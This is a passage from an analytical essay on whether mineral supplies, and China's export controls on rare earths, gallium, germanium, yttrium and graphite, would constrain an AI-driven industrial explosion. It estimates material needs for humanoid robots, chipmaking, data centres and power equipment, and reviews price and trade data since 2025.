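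Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar doubling time by a simpler method in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. American factories produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital they hold, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI to run the factories better. They also calculate that a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building more robots would also require new factories, which raises the estimate to about a year.

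Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots take over the work. In that earlier stage, better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. Factories making ten times as many motors would need roughly ten times as many magnets. If AI also raised the output of magnet plants outside China tenfold, a Chinese cut-off would leave the same proportion of demand unmet as it would have before the increase. Davidson and Hadshar leave resource limits out of their growth estimates for simplicity, so the case that minerals would not limit an automated economy rests mainly on Binder.

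### Why costlier mining hardly matters

An economy that keeps doubling soon uses up its best ore. Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, because miners must dig twice as much rock when the grade halves. Copper ore now averages about 0.5% copper. In an economy ten times as large, miners would be working ore of about 0.15%, and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining capital. Smelting costs would hardly change, since smelters receive much the same concentrate whatever the grade of the original ore.

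To see how much this matters, Binder multiplies the capital that mining needs per unit of output and recalculates the growth rate. The table converts his results into doubling times. With no increase in mining's capital needs, the economy doubles in 10.6 months.

| Industry whose capital needs rise | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 10.6 months | 10.7 months | 10.8 months | 11.1 months |
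| Iron, gold, silver and other metal ores | 10.7 months | 11.1 months | 11.7 months | 12.9 months |
| Oil and gas | 11.4 months | 14.3 months | 20.3 months | 35.7 months |
| All mining, including coal, oil and gas | 12.0 months | 16.7 months | 26.0 months | 50.1 months |

Only oil and gas make a large difference. For metals, Binder considers increases of 1.5 to 3 times realistic over the first several doublings, which would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year and lengthen the doubling time by eight days or so. Metal mining is simply too small a part of the economy to do more. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts all mining at only about 1% of output and concludes that natural resources alone would not prevent very fast growth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.)

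Rare earths are harder to scale up than copper because their ores yield the elements in fixed ratios, a constraint called the basket problem. According to an appendix to the series, dysprosium, which makes up 2–4% of the mass of a heat-resistant magnet, would run short first. At five to ten times today's magnet demand, mines that supplied enough dysprosium would produce far more of the other rare earths than anyone could sell.

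Binder proposes mining enough ore to supply the dysprosium and stockpiling or throwing away the rest. This would require mining and processing 50 to 100 times the mass of dysprosium wanted. He estimates that the mining capital needed per tonne would be 1.7 times today's level in an economy twice as large, 4 times in one five times as large, and 7 times in one ten times as large.

These figures are probably rough judgements. The appendix shows no calculation behind them and gives the same three figures for the platinum group metals, and Binder says that AI wrote much of the appendices. The reserve life of more than 230 years in the dysprosium entry is the world's reserves of all rare earths, about 90 million tonnes, divided by a year's output of all rare earths, so it does not measure how long the dysprosium-rich clays would last.

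Better figures would probably not change the result. Rare earths presumably belong with the "other metal ores" in the table. If that whole group, including iron, needed ten times as much capital, the economy would still double in 11.7 months. The rare earth market is worth about 0.01% of GDP outside China, so even if every step from mine to metal cost seven times as much, the total would be less than 0.1% of that GDP.

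### Scarce ore and missing plants

Binder's appendix deals with geological scarcity, meaning how much ore there is and how much harder it becomes to extract. When ore is scarce, miners move to poorer deposits and costs rise gradually over years. But China's leverage comes mostly from refining capacity that other countries lack. A country without the plants can have plenty of ore and still be unable to make a magnet from it.

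The United States still mines far more rare earth than it refines. The next step after refining is turning oxide into metal, and Nicholas Myers, an industry executive, told a panel recorded in Milken Institute's *Critical Minerals Securing Supply Chains* (2025) that China makes 97% of the world's rare earth metal. Myers has an interest in stressing the problem, but the figure is consistent with China's share of magnet making.

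Gallium, which Binder's list of metals leaves out, is a clearer case. Miners dig up roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year. At 50 grams of gallium per tonne, that ore contains about 22,500 tonnes of gallium, or 25 times annual world output. Not all of it is recoverable, but gallium shortages do not come from a lack of ore. An automated economy that made ten times as much aluminium would have ten times as much gallium passing through its refineries, but it would need recovery circuits to extract any of it.

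Scarcer or poorer ore slows both sides of an industrial race, so even a large effect on growth need not give either an advantage. But a shortage of refineries slows only the country that has it.

Binder counts the reserves of the whole world, including China's, but a single country may not have access to all of them, so geology still matters. In his August essay, he writes that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. That is true of iron and bauxite, but for dysprosium it would depend on deposits that few countries have developed.

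### What the model leaves out

The growth rate comes from a model of a closed economy. Binder sets exports to zero and has the model's own industries make every input, including the magnets that American firms now buy from China. He therefore assumes that the United States has a magnet industry of exactly the size it needs. That is reasonable for estimating how fast a mature automated economy could grow, but it removes the dependence on Chinese magnets that an embargo would exploit.

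Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the current American economy and calculates how quickly it could shift to the fast-growing mix. The calculation limits each industry's output to what its existing plants can make, so in principle it could reveal a missing industry. But Binder holds net exports fixed, on the assumption that "existing trade continues", and he divides the economy into only 71 industries. This groups solvent extraction tanks with all other kinds of chemical or metal plants, and the model treats their capacity as interchangeable.

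Input-output tables assume that each product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so more of one input cannot make up for less of another. If dysprosium had its own line in the tables, and the United States had no plants to refine it and no imports, the same equations would show every industry that needs it stopping at the start. The equations can therefore give either answer, depending on how finely statisticians divide industries. Neither answer would be realistic, since some motors can do without dysprosium and some manufacturers hold stocks.

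The tables also record purchases in dollars, which reflect the capital and labour needed to produce an input but are a poor guide to what happens without it, as with the $20 of rare earths in a car. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe a related problem in automation, which they call "weak links". They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Their weak links are tasks rather than materials, but either can limit the output of a much larger system.

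When a reader suggested that chip production might be the real bottleneck, Binder replied, under the name djbinder, that he was sceptical but had not looked in detail and might have missed bottlenecks "hidden within a larger sector". The chip industry is far larger than the rare earth industry, so if the tables can hide a bottleneck in chips, they can also hide one in dysprosium. In Part 4 of the series, Binder thinks mining and smelting bulk materials is unlikely to slow growth much, but finds it plausible that making complicated products such as robots, vehicles and chips could, because their supply chains are longer.

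### Whether a leader could do without trade

Davidson directly addresses the dependence between countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considers the case where growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output buys more robots and AI. In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output, so a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output grows faster than everyone else combined and eventually produces nearly everything.

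One objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Davidson gives the example of chips, for which the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography if it could not trade. He accepts that a sudden end to trade would do great economic damage, and supposes that every country's output might fall to a third. A leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also replace its imports gradually, so that its output never fell, or use its strong position to negotiate a better deal.

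The argument holds for a leader that chooses to stop trading and harms others as much as itself. An embargo on minerals could harm the leader more. If only the leader's output fell to a third, it would need to start with more than 75% of the world total to stay ahead of everyone else combined. Davidson suggests that the United States might reach about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise in the industrial revolution. A fall to a third would leave it with about 23% of the original world total, against the others' 30%. In his model, the others would then grow faster for as long as the shortage lasted.

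That is a severe example. The IMF working paper estimates that United States output would fall by 1.5% in the first year, and with a loss of that size a leader would need just 50.4% to stay ahead. A buildout of machines would lose more output than today's mostly service economy, but how much more depends on how many of the machines need magnets. American retaliation could also cut Chinese output.

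Gradual replacement of imports also depends on the supplier continuing to sell, and a supplier that sees its customers building refineries can stop before they finish. China's licensing system already collects the information China would need to decide when to do so.

Davidson is more doubtful about whether a leader could stop others from copying its technology. In refining, copying would help the United States. China's ban on exporting refining technology is meant to prevent this, and it is harder to work out a furnace schedule from a finished magnet than a robot's design by taking it apart. The leader might also be China rather than the United States, and China already has the refineries. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion that includes physical production may draw in countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

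### Building the missing plants

The best reply to these criticisms is that an automated economy could also build the refineries and magnet factories. These plants consist of tanks, pumps, furnaces and presses, and machinery and construction are the industries that Binder expects to expand most. AI could do much of the chemistry and engineering that foreign firms have had trouble learning. The plants would also be a tiny share of total construction, so a government that feared dependence on China could build several times the capacity it needed at relatively little cost.

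Construction time does not rule out fast growth either. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could put up most structures in three to six months. Even if buildings took four years, and the average piece of capital in them sat unused for about two, the automated economy he describes would still double in 17 months.

The reply is convincing for an economy that has already doubled a few times, but much weaker at the start. In a calculation of steady growth, every delay is expected, so the economy starts building each refinery early enough for it to open when other industries need it. An embargo comes as a surprise, so a refinery that takes two years to build opens two years late. Refineries also need time to reach full output after they are built. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds this delay for heavy process industries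 and notes that some steps, such as curing furnace linings and conditioning catalysts, have physical limits that adding robots cannot remove.

AI might also be able to do all the engineering before capable robots are available, which is the case *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers. Engineers' work might then go hundreds of times faster, but ASML would still depend on specialised suppliers to build its roughly 65 most advanced lithography machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. Solvent extraction tanks are far simpler than lithography machines, so refiners should face shorter waits. Equipment for coating magnets with dysprosium could be a tighter limit, since the IEA found only one supplier outside China.

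How long this early period would last is very uncertain. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls an AI economy that can sustain itself without people "a pretty late milestone", though she thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Before then, a country could be building robots and data centres very quickly while still importing its magnets. If Beijing then cut off those imports, the country's factories would have to rely on their stocks and whatever refineries people had already built.

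## How much robots, chips and power equipment need these materials

A cut in mineral supplies would affect some factories far more than others. A factory making motors designed around magnets has to stop when the magnets run out, while a manufacturer that can switch to a heavier or less efficient design only faces higher costs. An industrial explosion would need robots, chips and power equipment above all, and each depends on rare earths, gallium, germanium and graphite in a different way.

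### Magnets in a robot's joints

A robot moves each joint with an actuator, a unit that combines an electric motor with gears, bearings and sensors. The motor's torque, or turning force, depends on the strength of its magnets and the current in its coils. If the magnets are half as strong and nothing else changes, the motor needs twice the current for the same torque. Its coils then give off four times the heat, because heat rises with the square of the current.

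The designer can avoid the heat by building a bigger motor. The extra weight matters little in a machine that stands on a factory floor, but a humanoid has to carry its own motors. A heavier ankle needs a stronger knee, a stronger hip and a larger battery. In an example from the newsletter crosscurrents28, 200 extra grams at one joint add 1.3 kilograms to the whole robot. For this reason, over 95% of the motors in humanoids contain rare earth magnets, according to the market research firm IDTechEx.

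Analysts disagree about how much worse robots would be without NdFeB magnets. The newsletter says their motors would be four times the size. In *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, Alden, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects motors with ferrite magnets, a cheap ceramic type, to be only about 30% heavier for the same torque. Alden thinks most joints could handle the extra weight but the small ones in the hands would perform worse. If so, a lasting shortage would make robots clumsier without ending their production. A factory already set up to build an NdFeB design would still have to stop until its engineers had redesigned the joints.

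Published estimates of how much magnet a humanoid robot contains agree fairly well. Alden estimates 2 to 4.5 kilograms, and Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives 2 to 4 kilograms, spread over more than 40 motors. Much of the range comes from gearing. Western designers tend to use small motors with high gear ratios, while Chinese designers, who can buy magnets cheaply, often use larger motors with little gearing. An American robot may therefore need fewer magnets than a Chinese one.

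Magnets make up very little of the cost of building a humanoid robot. The newsletter claims that they account for 15–20% of it, but it also cites a magnet price of about $50 per kilogram. At that price, 4.5 kilograms cost $225, or 0.5% of the $46,000 that Morgan Stanley estimated for Tesla's Optimus. Even if the price rose tenfold, the robot would cost only about 4% more, so only a physical shortage of magnets would stop a company from building robots.

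The heat-resistant grades also need dysprosium. A US Department of Energy report lists 28 grams per kilogram for magnets that withstand 120 °C and 42 grams for those that withstand 150 °C. Alden averages the two figures and halves the result, because grain boundary diffusion often saves at least half the dysprosium. His estimate is 17.5 grams per kilogram of magnet, or 35 to 79 grams per robot. Robot makers do not disclose which grades they use, and moving one grade up or down would change the estimate by as much as 50%.

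### From one million humanoids to a hundred million

The table compares these amounts with an assumed world output of 250,000 tonnes of magnets a year. The IEA expects demand for the four magnet rare earths to grow by a third from 2024 and pass 120,000 tonnes in 2030, which implies about 90,000 tonnes in 2024. Rare earths make up 32% of a magnet's weight in the IEA's data on planned factories, so 90,000 tonnes would yield about 285,000 tonnes of magnets. The assumed output is lower because some of the metal goes into other products.

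For heavy rare earths, it uses Alden's total of 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium equivalent a year. This is 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium plus 800 tonnes of terbium multiplied by 2.5, because a gram of terbium is as effective as 2.5 grams of dysprosium.

| Humanoids a year | Magnets needed | Share of world magnet output | Dysprosium needed | Share of world heavy rare earth supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,000–4,500 t | 0.8–1.8% | 35–79 t | 0.7–1.7% |
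| 10 million | 20,000–45,000 t | 8–18% | 350–790 t | 7–17% |
| 100 million | 200,000–450,000 t | 80–180% | 3,500–7,900 t | 74–168% |

Most forecasts fall in the first two rows. Goldman Sachs expects 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035 in its base case, and the Bank of America Institute expects 10 million. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has projected 10 billion robots by 2040. Ryan Castilloux of the consultancy Adamas Intelligence told S&P Global (2026) that these would take more than 100 times the world's current annual magnet production. *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*, published earlier by his firm, put the figure at 186 times. Assuming 3 kilograms of magnets per robot and world production of 250,000 tonnes a year, it would be 120 times.

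A country that China has cut off has to rely on magnets made elsewhere, so its demand should be compared with that supply rather than the world total. China makes 94% of sintered magnets, and other countries make roughly 15,000 tonnes a year. Building one million humanoids a year would take between 13% and 30% of that. Building ten million would take more than all of it, even if none went to cars, aircraft or missiles.

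Dysprosium would run short sooner than neodymium and praseodymium. If China refines 99% of the heavy rare earths, other refiners produce about 47 tonnes of dysprosium a year, enough for between 0.6 and 1.3 million humanoid robots. Alden calculates that Lynas and MP Materials together refine about 7,800 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, enough for more than 8 million robots. China also does not require licences for these two metals.

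If humanoid production doubled every six months, it would grow from one million a year to ten million in 20 months. In that time, a country could go from having enough non-Chinese magnets for its robots to having too few, even if Chinese policy did not change.

It could also take magnets from other industries. Alden estimates that electric cars already use as much heavy rare earth each year as 26 million humanoids would, assuming an average of 1.4 kilograms of magnet per car. The IEA gives 2 to 4 kilograms per car motor, but its figure for electric cars' share of rare earth demand implies about 1.5 kilograms per car, which is close to Alden's assumption. A government that put robots first could cut car production to free up magnets. This would free the most magnets in China, which makes most of the world's electric cars but has the least need for extra magnets.

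Industrial arms vary much more in size than humanoids. The IEA calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of magnets China exported in 2025 would supply 9.2 million industrial motors, or about 6 kilograms each. An arm with one such motor in each of six joints would contain 37 kilograms of magnets. That is probably far too high, since the motors near the wrist are small. Even at that weight, the 570,000 arms that factories produce each year would need only 21,000 tonnes of magnets, about 8% of world output. Cost figures also suggest that motors are only part of the supply problem, since they made up 25% of the cost of an industrial robot in 2020 and precision gears made up 35%, according to SMM's *Rare Earth Permanent Magnets Carry Development Potentials Comparable to NEV Sector*.

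### Gears before magnets

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) also expect gears to run out first. They estimated the world's yearly output of each robot component and divided it by the number one robot needs, which gives the most robots that could be built in a year if every unit of that component went into robots. They estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were built in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months, though many buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

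| Component | Most humanoids a year from current world output |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Reducers are precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and Denain and Rivière assume each humanoid needs six, which gives the ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year. They count servo motors but not the magnets inside them. Building 500,000 humanoids a year would take 1,000 to 2,250 tonnes of magnets, less than 1% of world output. Worldwide, reducers would therefore limit robot production long before magnets did.

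In a country under embargo, magnets could replace reducers as the main limit on humanoid production soon after robots become useful enough to build in large numbers. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers require precise machining but no clean rooms or scarce materials. Fifteen million humanoids would need at least 30,000 tonnes of magnets, twice what countries other than China now make.

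More dexterous robots would bring both limits closer. Tesla's latest Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers follow, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Alden also finds ferrite magnets hardest to use in the hands. But Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing do not require such hands.

These figures assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. AI that designed factories and solved production problems faster would presumably raise the limits on gear and sensor production sooner. To make magnets, it would still need either dysprosium or a design that doesn't use it.

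### What happened to Optimus

The arm actuators in Tesla's Optimus robot use permanent magnets. In April 2025, less than three weeks after China began requiring export licences for heavy rare earths, Musk told investors that "Optimus was affected" by the "magnet issue from China", according to Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025). Tesla was still building the robot in very small numbers at the time. China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes, according to The Standard's *Musk says Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots affected by China's export curbs*.

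Bloomberg's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) mentioned a delay of weeks, while McKenna (2025) thought Tesla might wait six months or more for a licence. Musk then hoped to have thousands of robots by the end of the year. Five thousand would need at most 23 tonnes of magnets, a trivial amount on the world market. But magnets for a particular motor are custom parts, so a company that loses its supplier cannot simply buy the same weight elsewhere.

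Fifteen months later, Tesla was still installing its first production lines for Optimus and gave no count of robots built, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Musk called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made". The licences may have delayed Tesla by some weeks or months in 2025, but they cannot explain most of a delay that long. An embargo on magnets can stop little production until a company has a robot it can mass-produce.

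### AI accelerators and the chips around them

Chipmakers build AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, on silicon wafers, so a gallium embargo would not directly stop accelerator production. Hong (2025) is therefore wrong about accelerators when she says in *Access to Critical Minerals is the Achilles' Heel of Trump's AI Ambitions* that advanced chips require gallium compounds. She makes this claim as part of a broader argument that every layer of AI depends on critical minerals.

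Accelerators contain a little germanium. Chipmakers grow a thin layer of silicon mixed with germanium in some of the transistors, which strains the crystal so that current flows more easily. A film of pure germanium 50 nanometres thick, covering an entire 300-millimetre wafer, would weigh less than 20 milligrams. Even if the process wasted nine-tenths of the germanium, a kilogram would be enough for 5,000 wafers. A chipmaker could store several years' supply in a small space, but would need to keep it as the specialised gas its machines use.

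Gallium is used in the equipment around the accelerators. Gallium nitride transistors waste less power than silicon ones when they convert the high voltage entering a rack to the low voltage a chip needs. Silicon converters also work but are bulkier and run hotter, so losing gallium for power conversion would mainly add cost. Some of the lasers that send data between racks use gallium arsenide and have no silicon equivalent. Radio-frequency chips for radar and mobile networks depend heavily on both compounds, so a gallium embargo would threaten weapons production more than AI training.

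By 2030, data centres could consume more than 10% of the current world supply of gallium, according to an IEA estimate in Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan's electricity usage by 2030* (2025). At the 2025 rate of output, that is roughly 100 tonnes a year, about ten times the crude gallium now produced outside China. The shares for rare earths (3%), copper (2%) and silicon (2%) are much smaller, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*.

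Germanium is harder to avoid in optical fibre. It raises the refractive index of the glass core, which keeps the light inside. The IEA lists high-performance fibre among the uses with few substitutes. The core of an ordinary long-distance fibre is about 9 micrometres wide and weighs 0.14 grams per kilometre, and only a few per cent of that is germanium. But a fibre factory without germanium would have to stop making its standard product. Copper cables can connect accelerators within a rack, but at high speed they work only over a few metres. Without fibre, a data centre with plenty of accelerators could run many small jobs but could not join the chips into one large cluster for training.

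### The machines that make chips

An embargo could affect accelerator production indirectly, through the machines in chip factories. Etching machines carve circuits with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also eats away at the chamber walls. Particles from the walls would ruin the wafers, so equipment makers coat the chamber parts with yttria, an oxide of the rare earth yttrium. A coating a tenth of a millimetre thick takes about half a kilogram of yttria per square metre.

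The coating wears out, so chipmakers have to replace or recoat the parts regularly. A lack of yttrium would therefore gradually reduce the output of factories already running, whereas most of the other losses would only stop a country from adding machines. Of the materials on China's control list, yttrium is probably the one whose loss could most reduce accelerator production. The effect would take months, because factories keep spare parts and could use old ones for longer, though more chips would then be defective. The IEA adds that the yttrium market is so small that modest changes in demand can move the price sharply.

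Chipmaking machines also contain NdFeB magnets. In a lithography machine, magnetic motors move the wafer with nanometre precision, and the vacuum pumps and wafer-carrying robots contain other magnets. Using weaker magnets in the fastest of these motors would require a new design and long testing. But the quantities are small. ASML builds roughly 65 of its most advanced lithography machines a year. Even if each contained a tonne of magnets, which is a generous guess, the total would be about 65 tonnes. Magnet makers in Japan and Europe could supply that from current production if they had the dysprosium and governments put ASML ahead of car makers.

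### Drives, fans and servers

Most of the magnets in a data centre are in hard drives and cooling fans. The IEA calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of magnets China exported in 2025 would be enough for 6,700 AI data centres, or about 8.5 tonnes each. At $50 per kilogram, 8.5 tonnes would cost $425,000, a negligible part of a project that costs billions. The roughly 15,000 tonnes from other countries would equip more than 1,700 such data centres a year. A government willing to ration magnets could therefore protect its data centres from a magnet embargo much more easily than its car industry.

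A hard drive uses magnets to swing the arm that reads and writes data. Dysprosium helps these magnets keep their strength when the drive is warm. It does not prevent storage devices from overheating, contrary to what Hong writes. Without magnets, drive production would stop, and data centre operators would have to store more data on flash memory, which has no magnets but costs more per unit of storage. Fan makers could use larger motors with ferrite magnets, and many accelerators now rely on liquid cooling. Losing the magnets for drives and fans would raise costs and delay some orders, but would be unlikely to keep accelerators idle for long.

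### Turbines and batteries

Accelerators need electricity, and gas turbines are one of the quickest ways to supply a lot of it. The gas in a large modern turbine is hot enough to melt the metal blades, so the blades need air flowing through internal channels and a ceramic coating on the outside. The ceramic is zirconia, and manufacturers add 7–8% yttria to stabilise its crystals, because otherwise it would crack as it heated and cooled.

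A coating 0.3 millimetres thick contains about 120 grams of yttria per square metre. A turbine with 100 square metres of coated surface would carry around 12 kilograms, although spraying wastes a good deal more. Without the coating, an operator would have to run the turbine much cooler and get less power from it, so a manufacturer with no yttria could not deliver its current models. Turbines already in service would keep running until their next major overhaul, when workshops strip and recoat the blades.

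Besides yttrium, turbine makers need superalloys for their blades, which are mixtures based mainly on nickel that stay strong at high temperature. Aerospace accounts for about two-thirds of superalloy demand, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025* (2025), so power companies compete with makers of jet engines for the same materials.

The IEA's figures imply that an offshore wind turbine contains 8.9 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, as much as 2,000 to 4,500 humanoid robots. Permanent magnets allow the generator to turn slowly with the blades, so the turbine needs no gearbox. This matters most at sea, where repairs are expensive. Many onshore turbines use a gearbox and a generator with electromagnets. A magnet embargo would therefore stop production of some offshore models, but would only shift the rest of the industry towards designs that need more maintenance. A government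 short of magnets would probably give up offshore wind before robots.

Batteries depend on graphite in a more basic way, because it stores the lithium when the cell is charged. A gram of graphite can hold at most 0.372 ampere-hours of charge. In the lithium iron phosphate cells common in grid storage, which work at about 3.2 volts, that is 1.19 watt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour of storage therefore needs at least 0.84 kilograms of graphite, and about 1 kilogram in practice. Four hours of storage for a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 4,000 tonnes.

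World battery demand passed 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). At about 1 kilogram per kilowatt-hour, those batteries would contain roughly 1.5 million tonnes of graphite. That is more than a thousand times world gallium output, so a useful stockpile of graphite would be bulky and expensive. A cell factory would stop within weeks of using up its graphite. But China also makes most of the world's battery cells, and a country that imports cells depends on those factories even if it has graphite.

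Price matters somewhat more for batteries than for magnets. The IEA estimates that storage systems would cost about 5% more if battery material prices tripled. A data centre developer could still easily pay 5% more to have power a year earlier.

### Where these minerals are not the constraint

Much of the equipment that now delays new data centres contains no significant amount of these materials. Transformers consist mainly of special steel, copper or aluminium windings, and insulation. The IEA reports that manufacturers' order backlogs for power transformers grew between 2020 and 2024, before China restricted heavy rare earths. If a data centre has to wait two years for its transformers, a six-month wait for its fans does not delay it further.

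Copper may be the larger problem for power supply. Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* quotes an analyst who says that for power "you need copper more than anything else". The IEA expects mine supply to fall 25% short of demand in 2035. China has about half of the world's copper smelting capacity, but smelters in other countries run at less than 70% of capacity and could process more ore if it were available. A copper shortage would also slow China's own buildout, so copper gives China much less leverage than dysprosium does.

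Most solar panels use silicon cells, which contain at most a trace of gallium. China dominates the industry because it has the factories, and it could restrict panel exports without limiting exports of any of the minerals on its control list. The main exception is the cadmium telluride panel, which is the speciality of First Solar, the largest American manufacturer. China has required export licences for some tellurium products since February 2025.

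The table compares the main uses. The times are rough estimates that assume ordinary stocks, no special allocation by governments and a complete cut in supply from China.

| Material | Use | Amount per unit | Consequence of a cut | Time until it is felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB magnets | Humanoid robot | 2–4.5 kg, with 35–79 g of dysprosium | Stops production until engineers redesign the joints | Weeks |
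| NdFeB magnets | Industrial arm | Probably well under 37 kg | Stops current models; heavier motors could replace some | Weeks to months |
| NdFeB magnets | Advanced lithography machine | Under 1 t (guess) | Stops new machines; existing ones keep running | Months |
| NdFeB magnets | AI data centre | 8.5 t | Stops hard drives; adds cost for fans | Weeks to months |
| NdFeB magnets | Offshore wind turbine | 8.9 t | Stops gearless models; others need more maintenance | Months |
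| Yttrium | Etching machine | About 0.5 kg of yttria per m² of coating | Gradually cuts output of existing chip factories | Months |
| Yttrium | Gas turbine | About 0.12 kg of yttria per m² of coating | Stops new turbines; delays overhauls | Months for new turbines, years for those in service |
| Gallium | Power converters, lasers and radio chips | About 100 t a year for all data centres by 2030 | Adds cost to converters; stops some lasers and radar | Months |
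| Germanium | Optical fibre | Well under 1 g per km | Stops standard fibre, which limits large AI clusters | Months |
| Germanium | AI accelerators | Under 20 mg per wafer, before waste | Could stop production, but a small stock lasts years | Months without a special stock |
| Graphite | Grid battery | About 1 kg per kWh | Stops cell factories outside China | Weeks to months |
| None of these | Transformers, cables and most solar panels | – | No direct effect | – |

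## What the restrictions did to prices and factories

China has never completely cut off the whole world from any of these materials for long. It came closest with magnets, whose exports collapsed for about two months in the spring of 2025, and with yttrium, which American buyers could hardly get for most of a year. Prices outside China rose several-fold and some car plants closed for days or weeks, but most factories kept running.

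### Two prices for one metal

By spring 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. If exporters could ship freely, they would buy in China and sell in Europe until the gap was little more than freight and taxes, so a gap this large means that export licences are holding back supply. European magnet makers therefore pay about five times as much for dysprosium as their Chinese competitors do. The IEA reports no comparable gap for graphite.

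Prices of the minor metals had begun to rise in 2024, but heavy rare earth prices jumped after the April 2025 controls. Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) cites data from the consultancy Argus showing that dysprosium and terbium prices outside China rose four- to fivefold in the thirteen months after the controls began, while yttrium prices rose about 140-fold. Yttrium cost $8 per kilogram at the end of 2024 and reached $126 during 2025, according to PC Gamer's *A vital rare earth element you've probably never heard of* (2025). A 140-fold rise from $8 would put the price at around $1,100.

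Even at $1,100 a kilogram, the 12 kilograms of yttria on the blades of a large gas turbine would cost only about $13,000, and the turbine sells for tens of millions. Manufacturers can easily pay that, which helps explain why the price had to rise so far before enough buyers dropped out. Few people trade yttrium, though, so a few desperate buyers can set the quoted price.

Dysprosium and terbium allow a rough check on how quickly buyers adjust. Chinese exports of the two metals and yttrium together had fallen by about half. In the formula that links a supply cut to a price rise, that fall and a four- to fivefold price rise imply that the elasticities of demand and of other producers' supply add up to between 0.43 and 0.5. The energy-market estimates that Parsons and colleagues quote add up to 0.16 in the short run and 0.95 in the long run. After a year, then, buyers had adjusted more than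 the short-run estimates imply but much less than the long-run ones do. The calculation treats the three metals as one and ignores the few producers outside China, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

Magnet prices rose less than the prices of the metals in them. A Benchmark Mineral Intelligence analyst told Reuters that manufacturers were paying 1.5 to 3 times as much for magnets as before the controls.

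The restrictions cost China little in lost sales. Its rare earth exports, apparently not counting magnets, were worth $82 million in October 2026, up 45% from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). By comparison, its car exports that month were worth $19.7 billion.

### Magnet exports since April 2025

Chinese magnet shipments to the world fell by about 75% in May 2025, according to *How vulnerable is the euro area* (Banin, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Central Bank. The United States received 46 tonnes that month, compared with its usual 560 or so. Exports recovered quickly after the London talks in June. In July, shipments to the United States were 0.2% below their 2024 monthly average, according to S&P Global.

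The recovery did not last for American buyers. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) compared Chinese customs data for the six months after the October 2025 truce with the same months in the four previous years. Six-month periods are a safer basis for comparison than single months, because shipments of some rare earth metals often drop to zero for a month or more even in normal times.

| Destination | Magnets received, November 2025 to April 2026 | Change from the four-year average |
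|---|---|---|
| World | 33,200 t | +25% |
| European Union | 14,100 t | +36% |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 4,590 t | +22% |
| South Korea | 3,690 t | +29% |
| United States | 3,060 t | −9% |
| Japan | 1,400 t | +50% |
| United Kingdom | 314 t | −4% |

China thus sold more magnets than ever but sent fewer to the United States, despite their recent truce. Evenett suggests that this may be a delayed punishment for the trade war, though he notes that export volumes also depend on demand. Shipments to the United States in the first part of 2026 were still 20% below the 2022–24 average, according to Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026). In August they were 512 tonnes, 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The research firm Capital Economics blamed slower licence approvals and thought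 China was testing the limits of the truce. Exports to Germany also fell in August, by 22%.

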